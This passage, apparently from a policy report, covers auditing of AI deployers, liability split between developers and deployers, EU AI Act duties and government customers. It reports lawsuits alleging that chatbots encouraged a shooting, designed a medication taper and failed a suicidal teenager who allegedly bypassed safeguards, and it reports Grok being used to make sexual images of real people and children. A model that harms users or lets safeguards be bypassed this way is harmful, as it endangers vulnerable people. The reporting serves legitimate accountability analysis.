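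The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot on MyCity, a website for city services, appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. But audits do not guarantee that problems get fixed. City & State (2026) reported that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations the State Comptroller made in 2023, and still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

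### Auditing a deployer step by step

Suppose a health insurer uses a hosted model to recommend which claims to pay. Its contract requires a doctor to review every denial and lets the developer send in an independent examiner.

The auditor first has to decide which products, offices, subcontractors and months to examine. The insurer should not decide this alone, because it could leave out the department with the most complaints. The auditor can check the insurer's list of uses against the developer's invoices. If the listed uses explain only 60% of the insurer's traffic, the auditor should find out what produces the rest.

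The standard should be precise enough for two competent auditors to reach the same conclusion. One example of such a standard is "a licensed doctor opens the patient's file before confirming a denial". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Under such rules, a lenient auditor and a strict one can both claim to have followed the law.

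The auditor then needs the original logs, since an extract from the insurer could omit the worst cases. Comparing the number of log entries with the developer's count of requests may reveal deletions. Staff can describe what isn't in the logs, such as a manager's unwritten target for denials. The auditor should interview them privately, and the contract should forbid the insurer from punishing them for what they say.

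Nobody can read every file, so the auditor takes a sample. If doctors skip the file in a share b of denials, the chance that a random sample of n denials contains at least one such case is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 denials has about a 95% chance of including at least one file that doctors skipped if they skip 1% of the files, but only a 26% chance if they skip 0.1%. Because random sampling often misses rare faults, the auditor should also pick cases that look risky, such as denials of expensive treatment, decisions by the fastest reviewers, and claims that patients later won on appeal.

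The auditor's report should separate isolated errors from habits, and carelessness from deliberate concealment. The insurer should be able to correct factual mistakes in the report but not change its conclusions. Each finding needs a remedy, a deadline and a second test. If doctors have been confirming denials without reading them, the insurer should reopen those claims as well as change its procedure. The auditor should tell the developer about a serious breach at once, so that the developer can suspend the feature.

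Someone should publish a summary of the audit that gives its scope, standard, dates and main findings. A contract signed before the audit starts should require this, because if the insurer can wait for the results before deciding whether to publish, the public will mostly see favorable ones.

A checklist for this insurer might look like this:

| What to check | Evidence | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
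| Uses of the model | List of uses, compared with invoices | Traffic that no listed use explains |
| Doctors' review | Time spent and files opened for 300 random denials | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Doctors' independence | Share of recommendations they overrule, and how the insurer pays them | No overrulings in thousands of cases, or bonuses for denials |
| Response to errors | Invented claims with obvious mistakes, placed in the queue | Doctors confirm the mistaken denials |
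| Logins | Active accounts, compared with the payroll | Shared accounts, or accounts of people who have left |
| Notice to patients | Letters sent with the sampled denials | No mention that AI was involved |
| Complaints | Complaints the insurer received, compared with those it passed on | Missing complaints about the model |
| Changes | History of the instructions given to the model | Major changes without a new test |

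The insurer should agree in advance to receive the invented claims but not know when they will arrive. This test is valuable because it measures what the doctors do when they believe the decision is real.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

All of this depends on the auditor's honesty. The best experimental evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The system had strong formal safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

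Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
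- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old rules, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. In a summary of their research, Duflo and colleagues say that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when 59% were. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

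The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the old rules had corrupted ordinary firms, and that the improvement did not come from hiring better ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because only they risked the regulator's harshest penalties, such as being closed or having their electricity cut off.

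Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They combined them because an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no repeat readings, and because a reputation for leniency would still attract business if plants chose their auditors.

Most of this arrangement could work for AI. A developer could require high-risk deployers to pay into a fund instead of hiring their own auditors, and an outside body could assign the auditors and re-check a fifth of their work. An auditor who falsified ten reports would have about an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. Re-checking is easier for AI in one respect, because a second examiner can read the same stored logs, whereas a factory's pollution may have changed by the time someone returns.

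AI audits would differ from the Gujarat audits in important ways. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, but two honest examiners could disagree about whether a doctor's review was thorough, so re-checks will catch dishonest AI auditors only if the standard is precise. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and AI may not have enough qualified auditors for random assignment to help much. Finally, the factories cut their pollution because they had reason to fear the regulator, whereas a deployer has little reason to fear an auditor's report if the developer would never suspend a profitable customer.

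The new rules also did not make more plants submit audits. Each year, roughly three in ten plants sent in no report. Some had closed or changed their products, but others claimed the requirement did not apply to them.

### How employers avoided New York City's audit law

Claims of this kind undermined New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

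The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the New York law requires only that employers report the ratio, however low it is.

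For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ among other employers.

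The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is breaking it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

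Employers also seem to have chosen which results to publish. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result could be rational, because publishing it might help a rejected applicant sue for much more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

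Gerchick and colleagues later found similar evidence. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which could hide impact ratios below 0.8.

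The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter that also covers the hiring law, adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

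The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and lists algorithmic decisions among the enforcement priorities. But employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so more inspectors will not fully solve the problem.

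A developer can avoid this mistake by listing in its contracts the uses that require an audit, such as screening job applicants or denying insurance claims, regardless of how much weight the deployer says it gives the model's output. The contracts can also require the auditor to send its conclusions to the developer and the deployer at the same time, so that the deployer cannot hide a bad result.

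### Levels of assurance

How much an honest audit establishes depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

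They recommend AAL-1 for leading AI generally and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. In one early example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The same idea would help with deployers. An auditor who reads only policies that the insurer selected can confirm that they exist, while one who chooses which files to read and interviews the doctors can also tell whether staff follow them. Ruling out deliberate concealment would be much harder, because an insurer could run some claims through another company's model and keep them out of the logs.

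State and European rules focus mostly on developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers intentional misuse, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it only partly. None of the three provides for audits of deployers.

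### Whether evaluators should need a licence

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would periodically examine the leading developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

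The evaluators would not need a licence, and safety advocates criticised this along with other features of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Much of the anger concerned other provisions, such as one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*). Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible but promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

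Registration lets the government know who the evaluators are. Licensing would also let the government reject incompetent evaluators and revoke the licences of dishonest ones, which would give evaluators a reason to stay honest. The objection is that AI has few experienced evaluators and its methods change quickly, so a slow or outdated licensing exam could keep good evaluators out. Officials could also use the exam to exclude critics.

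The Gujarat experiment suggests that a licence would not be enough. The auditors there already needed certification, which the regulator could withdraw, but they still filed false reports until someone re-checked their work. The experiment also shows a weakness in the draft's payment rule, which would forbid a bonus for a good result. If a developer can choose its evaluator, a lenient evaluator can still hope for more work next year. Assigning evaluators at random would do more to remove that incentive than a rule about individual payments.

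Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators at several levels and creating a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The non-profit could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A sensible compromise would let any registered evaluator carry out routine evaluations but require accreditation and re-checks when a government or developer relies on the result to release a dangerous capability.

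### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Audits are expensive, and a small deployer may be unable to afford one. Whether an audit is worth its price depends on how much harm it prevents. If it costs $50,000 and the misuse it guards against would do $10 million of damage, it pays for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that misuse by half a percentage point. That is plausible for the insurer but not for a shop whose chatbot gives opening hours. A developer could audit its riskiest deployers every year and a small random selection of the others, so that any deployer might be audited. However, if only careful developers demand audits, some customers will move to competitors that don't, which is a good argument for requiring audits by law.

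Deployers may also object to showing outsiders their patients' records or trade secrets. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and to security testers who try to break into their systems. Auditors can read the most sensitive files on the deployer's premises and take away only notes. Someone at an auditing firm could still leak what they saw, and a firm that audits many deployers is an attractive target for thieves. If the deployer is a law firm with privileged documents, it may be better for the developer to withhold a dangerous capability than to rely on an audit.

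Auditors can also start to serve the interests of the organisations they examine. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after frauds that their auditors failed to expose, and Brundage and colleagues cite them as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend disclosing financial ties and imposing a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. Handing all audits to the government would remove the commercial pressure, but public officials' work needs checking too. The New York agency found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17.

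The most serious objection is that an audit can make people trust a deployer more than the evidence justifies. When New York's law took effect, some news reports said it made companies prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although the law sets no limit on bias. An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer updates the model or the deployer changes its instructions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change.

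A published audit should also include an estimate of how much misuse it could have missed. If the insurer's auditor finds no unread files among 300 random denials, doctors could still be leaving the file unread in nearly 1% of denials. At that rate, a doctor who confirms 400 denials a day would deny almost 1,000 patients in a working year without reading their files.

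## Dividing legal responsibility between developer and deployer

Suppose the insurer's doctor denies a patient's claim without reading the file. The patient goes without treatment, becomes seriously ill and sues. The insurer is the obvious defendant, but her lawyers may also sue the developer whose model recommended the denial. The contract between the two companies can settle which of them bears the cost, but she never signed it, so it doesn't stop her from suing either one. The court will apply tort law, which governs when someone who causes harm must compensate the victim, and it may assign responsibility differently than a moral judgment would.

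### Four ideas a court would use

In most such cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than was reasonable, and harmed her as a result. Courts have decided few AI cases, so they borrow rules from cases about cars, weapons and medicines. The rules below come mainly from US law and vary between states.

Manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses when someone stands on it may be defective, even though chairs are made for sitting. The maker of a talking toy should likewise expect a small child to ask it about matches. The EU's AI Act uses the same idea, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital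 Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The defendant may reply that a criminal, not the company, caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated a stranger's deliberate crime as an intervening cause that relieves the earlier party of liability, unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier party's conduct careless. For example, a quarry that leaves its explosives unlocked may still be liable for what a thief does with them. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known the attacker's plans in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had reviewed the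 attacker's account and considered calling the police.

Negligent entrustment means handing a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is unfit to have it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. A developer might be liable for negligent entrustment if it banned a debt-collection agency for sending threats and then reopened the account because the agency offered to double its order. Courts developed the rule for physical objects, so the developer could argue that it doesn't cover a hosted service. The rule also gives developers a reason not to monitor customers closely, because a court can hold what they learn against them. The "should know" standard weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

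Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who know the patient and decide on the treatment. Suppose an AI developer tells a hospital that its model often misreads children's scans, and a doctor relies on the model for a child anyway. The developer could argue that it had warned the right party. This defence concerns only warnings, so it would not excuse a badly designed model, and courts have not settled whether it applies to AI. It also requires an intermediary, such as a doctor. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication. If they are right that ChatGPT gave her the schedule directly, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it had left the decision to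 a doctor.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

Tort law mostly applies after someone is hurt. The EU's AI Act gives companies duties beforehand, based on their role. The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, or puts its own system to use. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. If Carta and its customers operated in the EU, Carta would be the provider of Lighthouse and the hospital its deployer, although both are deployers in the wider sense this report has used so far.

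The provider of a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, must give companies that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. That information includes the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy and the technical requirements for integrating it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

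Most of deployers' duties under the EU AI Act apply when they use AI for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. Public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

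A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that buys a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants would become a provider by changing the system's purpose. It would then have to meet the provider's duties, such as having the system assessed against the Act's requirements. The original provider must help by supplying documents, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The original provider can therefore avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms, which may leave the employer without the information it needs to fulfil its own duties.

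The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold for when a company that retrains a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the altered model. The retraining must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers will come near that, though much less retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for them were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

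| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No banned practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
| Give information to companies that build on a general-purpose model | Model providers | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Tell people about certain AI use, such as deepfakes | Providers and deployers | August 2026 |
| No sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and no child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
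| Oversight, logs and incident reports for high-risk uses such as hiring | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| A provider's duties after renaming, modifying or repurposing a system | Deployers that become providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the Commission can fine a developer that tells an employer's software supplier too little about its model, but nobody can fine the employer under the Act for failing to supervise the hiring tool built on that model. Until December 2027, other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, and the employer's contracts govern its conduct.

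### Product liability and the state laws

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they took all reasonable care. It counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

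This liability also extends to suppliers, including model developers. If a defective model makes a toy dangerous, an injured child's family can claim the full amount from either the toymaker or the model's developer, and the two companies can then argue over their shares. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one.

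The directive does much less for victims of deliberate misuse. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so someone who loses savings to an AI-written fraud cannot use it to recover the money. The victim would also have to show that the model was defective, not just that a criminal found it useful. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, including claims against deployers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

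In the United States, the new state laws on the most advanced models regulate only developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Neither law lets victims sue for a breach. The laws may still help victims indirectly, because a developer that has published its assessment of a danger will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

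Another California law, AB 316, matters more for dividing responsibility. Since January 2026 it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer and deployer can still argue that the other was at fault.

### Why a weak rule on the deployer can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to identify a danger in regulating only the deployer, which may seem the natural target because it knows how it uses the model.

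In their simplest model, a developer first brings a product from zero to some level of safety, a. A deployer then raises it to a final level, b, which cannot be lower than a. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises in proportion to b, and the two firms share it. Each additional bit of safety costs more than the last. With the simplest numbers and an equal split, the profits are

developer's profit = b/2 − a²

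deployer's profit = b/2 − (b − a)²

The developer moves first, so it has to predict how the deployer will respond. Without any rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer also does best by contributing 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.40. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule still makes it less safe. If the developer contributes nothing, the deployer must raise its own contribution from 0.25 to 0.40, which costs 0.16. Its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.20 but has no costs, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it made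 before. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Deployer 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
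| Developer 0.30, deployer 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

With an equal split, a minimum safety requirement on the deployer changes nothing if it is below 0.375, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting back on its own safety work. Between 0.375 and 0.50, the requirement makes the product less safe. A stricter requirement raises safety, but the developer still leaves most of the safety work to the deployer and takes nearly all the profit. Requirements on both firms achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than they would be with no rule. Each firm would gain if both did more, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do so.

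Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the developer and deployer both receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the deployer lowers final safety. They do not prove that the reduction is large. In their worked example, where the firms also bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers final safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit misuse badly. Customers in the theoretical model pay for safety, which gives the developer a reason to provide some voluntarily. Real customers may pay little to prevent fraud against strangers, so there may be no voluntary effort for a weak rule to displace. The deployer in the theoretical model also always obeys the rule and can replace any safety work the developer leaves out. In practice, a small deployer may ignore the rule, and it can add a filter but usually cannot do the developer's refusal training.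 The theorem also has only one deployer, but a real developer sells to thousands. If only the hospitals among them had to meet a minimum safety standard, a developer that cut safety would make its AI model less attractive to all the others. However, in another example in the paper, with three deployers, a rule on the deployers alone made two of the products less safe.

Nobody has tested the prediction on real AI companies, so it is a reason for caution more than a forecast. In Europe, when the high-risk rules start to apply, they will fall on the companies that make and use a hiring tool. The developer of a model without systemic risk will owe those companies mainly information. If the prediction holds, that developer might leave more of the safety work to them.

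### When the developer is also the deployer

The best-known cases so far avoid the problem of dividing responsibility, because one company both made the model and offered it to the public.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company never intervened. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and blamed any harm at least partly on his misuse of the product. It said that its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

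The dispute is about foreseeable misuse. A clause barring unsupervised teenagers is weak evidence that a company could not foresee them using a free and popular product. The 100 appeals to seek help are better evidence of care, but they also suggest that the system had detected the danger, so a jury could ask why the conversations continued.

Many similar suits have followed. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco court who are still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

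A Florida case more directly addressed whether a developer is liable for harm from a deployer's product. After her son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, and Google, which she alleged had supplied part of the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how much responsibility Google bore.

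The investigations into Grok concern a model and a social network with the same owner. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X put the responsibility on users, warning in a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

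The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports had to cover it. If she is right, a serious risk went unassessed between two parts of one business, and the same could plausibly happen between a developer and a deployer that have little contact. She still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026.

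Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation in January 2026 and was still issuing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

The EU has also banned AI systems that make such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). It covers both supplying and using such a system, so neither a developer nor a deployer can avoid it by blaming the other. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

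### Who should pay

A legislature could make the developer liable for harmful misuse, or the deployer, or both.

| | Developer liable | Deployer liable | Both liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Builds better safeguards, but deployers may take less care | Deployers watch their users, but the developer may do less | Each has a reason to act, and a reason to blame the other |
| Ability to pay | Good for the largest companies | Poor for many small firms | The victim can turn to whichever has money |
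| Small and open developers | Heavy burden | Little burden | Depends on exemptions and on how the law divides the cost |

One reason to hold the developer liable is that it can fix a fault once for everyone. But it may know nothing about the insurer's doctor who never opens a file, and if it had to pay for his conduct, it might refuse to serve insurers. Holding only the deployer liable puts the duty on the company that can supervise the doctor. This works well for harms that depend on the setting, but badly for a flaw in the model that no deployer could have found.

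Many deployers also could not pay a large injury claim, so liability gives them too little reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs a small firm $300,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million claim by one percentage point. It prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so the firm should take it. But if the firm owns only $2 million, that is the most it can lose, and the precaution saves it just $20,000 in expected liability.

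When the developer and deployer are both liable and one is bankrupt, legal rules determine who bears the loss. For example, a court might award a victim $10 million and find the deployer 80% responsible and the developer 20%, when the deployer has only $1 million. If each company owes just its own share, the victim receives $3 million. If each owes the full amount, as under the EU's product liability rules, the victim receives all $10 million, and the developer pays $9 million of it for harm that was mostly the deployer's fault. Developers reasonably call this unfair, but the alternative leaves the unpaid part of the loss with the victim, who was not at fault and had no say in choosing the deployer. For death and serious injury, it seems better to compensate the victim in full, provided the developer failed to take a precaution that would have helped.

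Full liability would be hardest on developers who publish weights. They often earn nothing from the people who use the model, and they cannot withdraw anyone's access or raise prices to cover claims. A university that released a small translation model might stop publishing its models. The EU directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a product for sale is liable for the software's defects. This protects the university and still leaves the victim someone to sue. The exemption is harder to justify for a model that could help start an epidemic, because such a model is just as dangerous when it is free.

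Insurance can partly solve the problem of firms that cannot pay. If the law required the small firm above to carry $50 million of coverage, an insurer that could observe whether the firm took the precaution might reduce its premium by up to $500,000 for doing so. The firm would then have a reason to spend the $300,000 on the precaution. The insurer would also have a reason to demand audits.

Insurers have so far been cautious about covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a deployer's ordinary business policy may no longer cover its chatbot. Insurers have few past losses to base premiums on. They also prefer risks that strike one customer at a time, whereas a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of deployers in the same week. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing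 by the insured, so insurance is more useful against careless deployers than criminal ones.

Liability for the largest losses could follow the rules for nuclear power. Many countries make a plant's operator liable for an accident regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance. In the United States, if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance, all operators must also contribute to a common fund. Requiring the leading AI developers to set up a similar fund would give each a financial reason to care about misuse by the others' customers. The fund could compensate the victims of a blackout or a very large fraud. However, an epidemic could cost more than the companies' combined assets, and liability beyond that amount would give them no further reason to prevent it.

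## When the deployer is a government

Victims can sue most deployers, which gives those companies a financial reason to prevent misuse. Suing a government is harder, and a government also has powers that other customers lack. It can classify what it does with a model, so that the developer and the public never learn of it. It can interpret or change the laws that limit it. It can also punish a supplier that refuses its terms.

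These powers weaken most of the safeguards that work on other customers. Secrecy obstructs monitoring and audits, and a developer cannot count on a leak like the one that helped journalists expose an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Microsoft's cloud. A ban on illegal use does little to restrain a customer that can decide what is legal. Governments that bought Pegasus spyware, for example, decided for themselves whom to call a terrorist. A developer that suspends a government's access may also lose much more than one contract, especially if that government decides which other customers the developer may serve.

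### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy to let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The two remaining bans were on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

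Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used special models called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. Anthropic also could not read the prompts or shut down a model after delivering it, so it was relying on the Pentagon's promise to comply.

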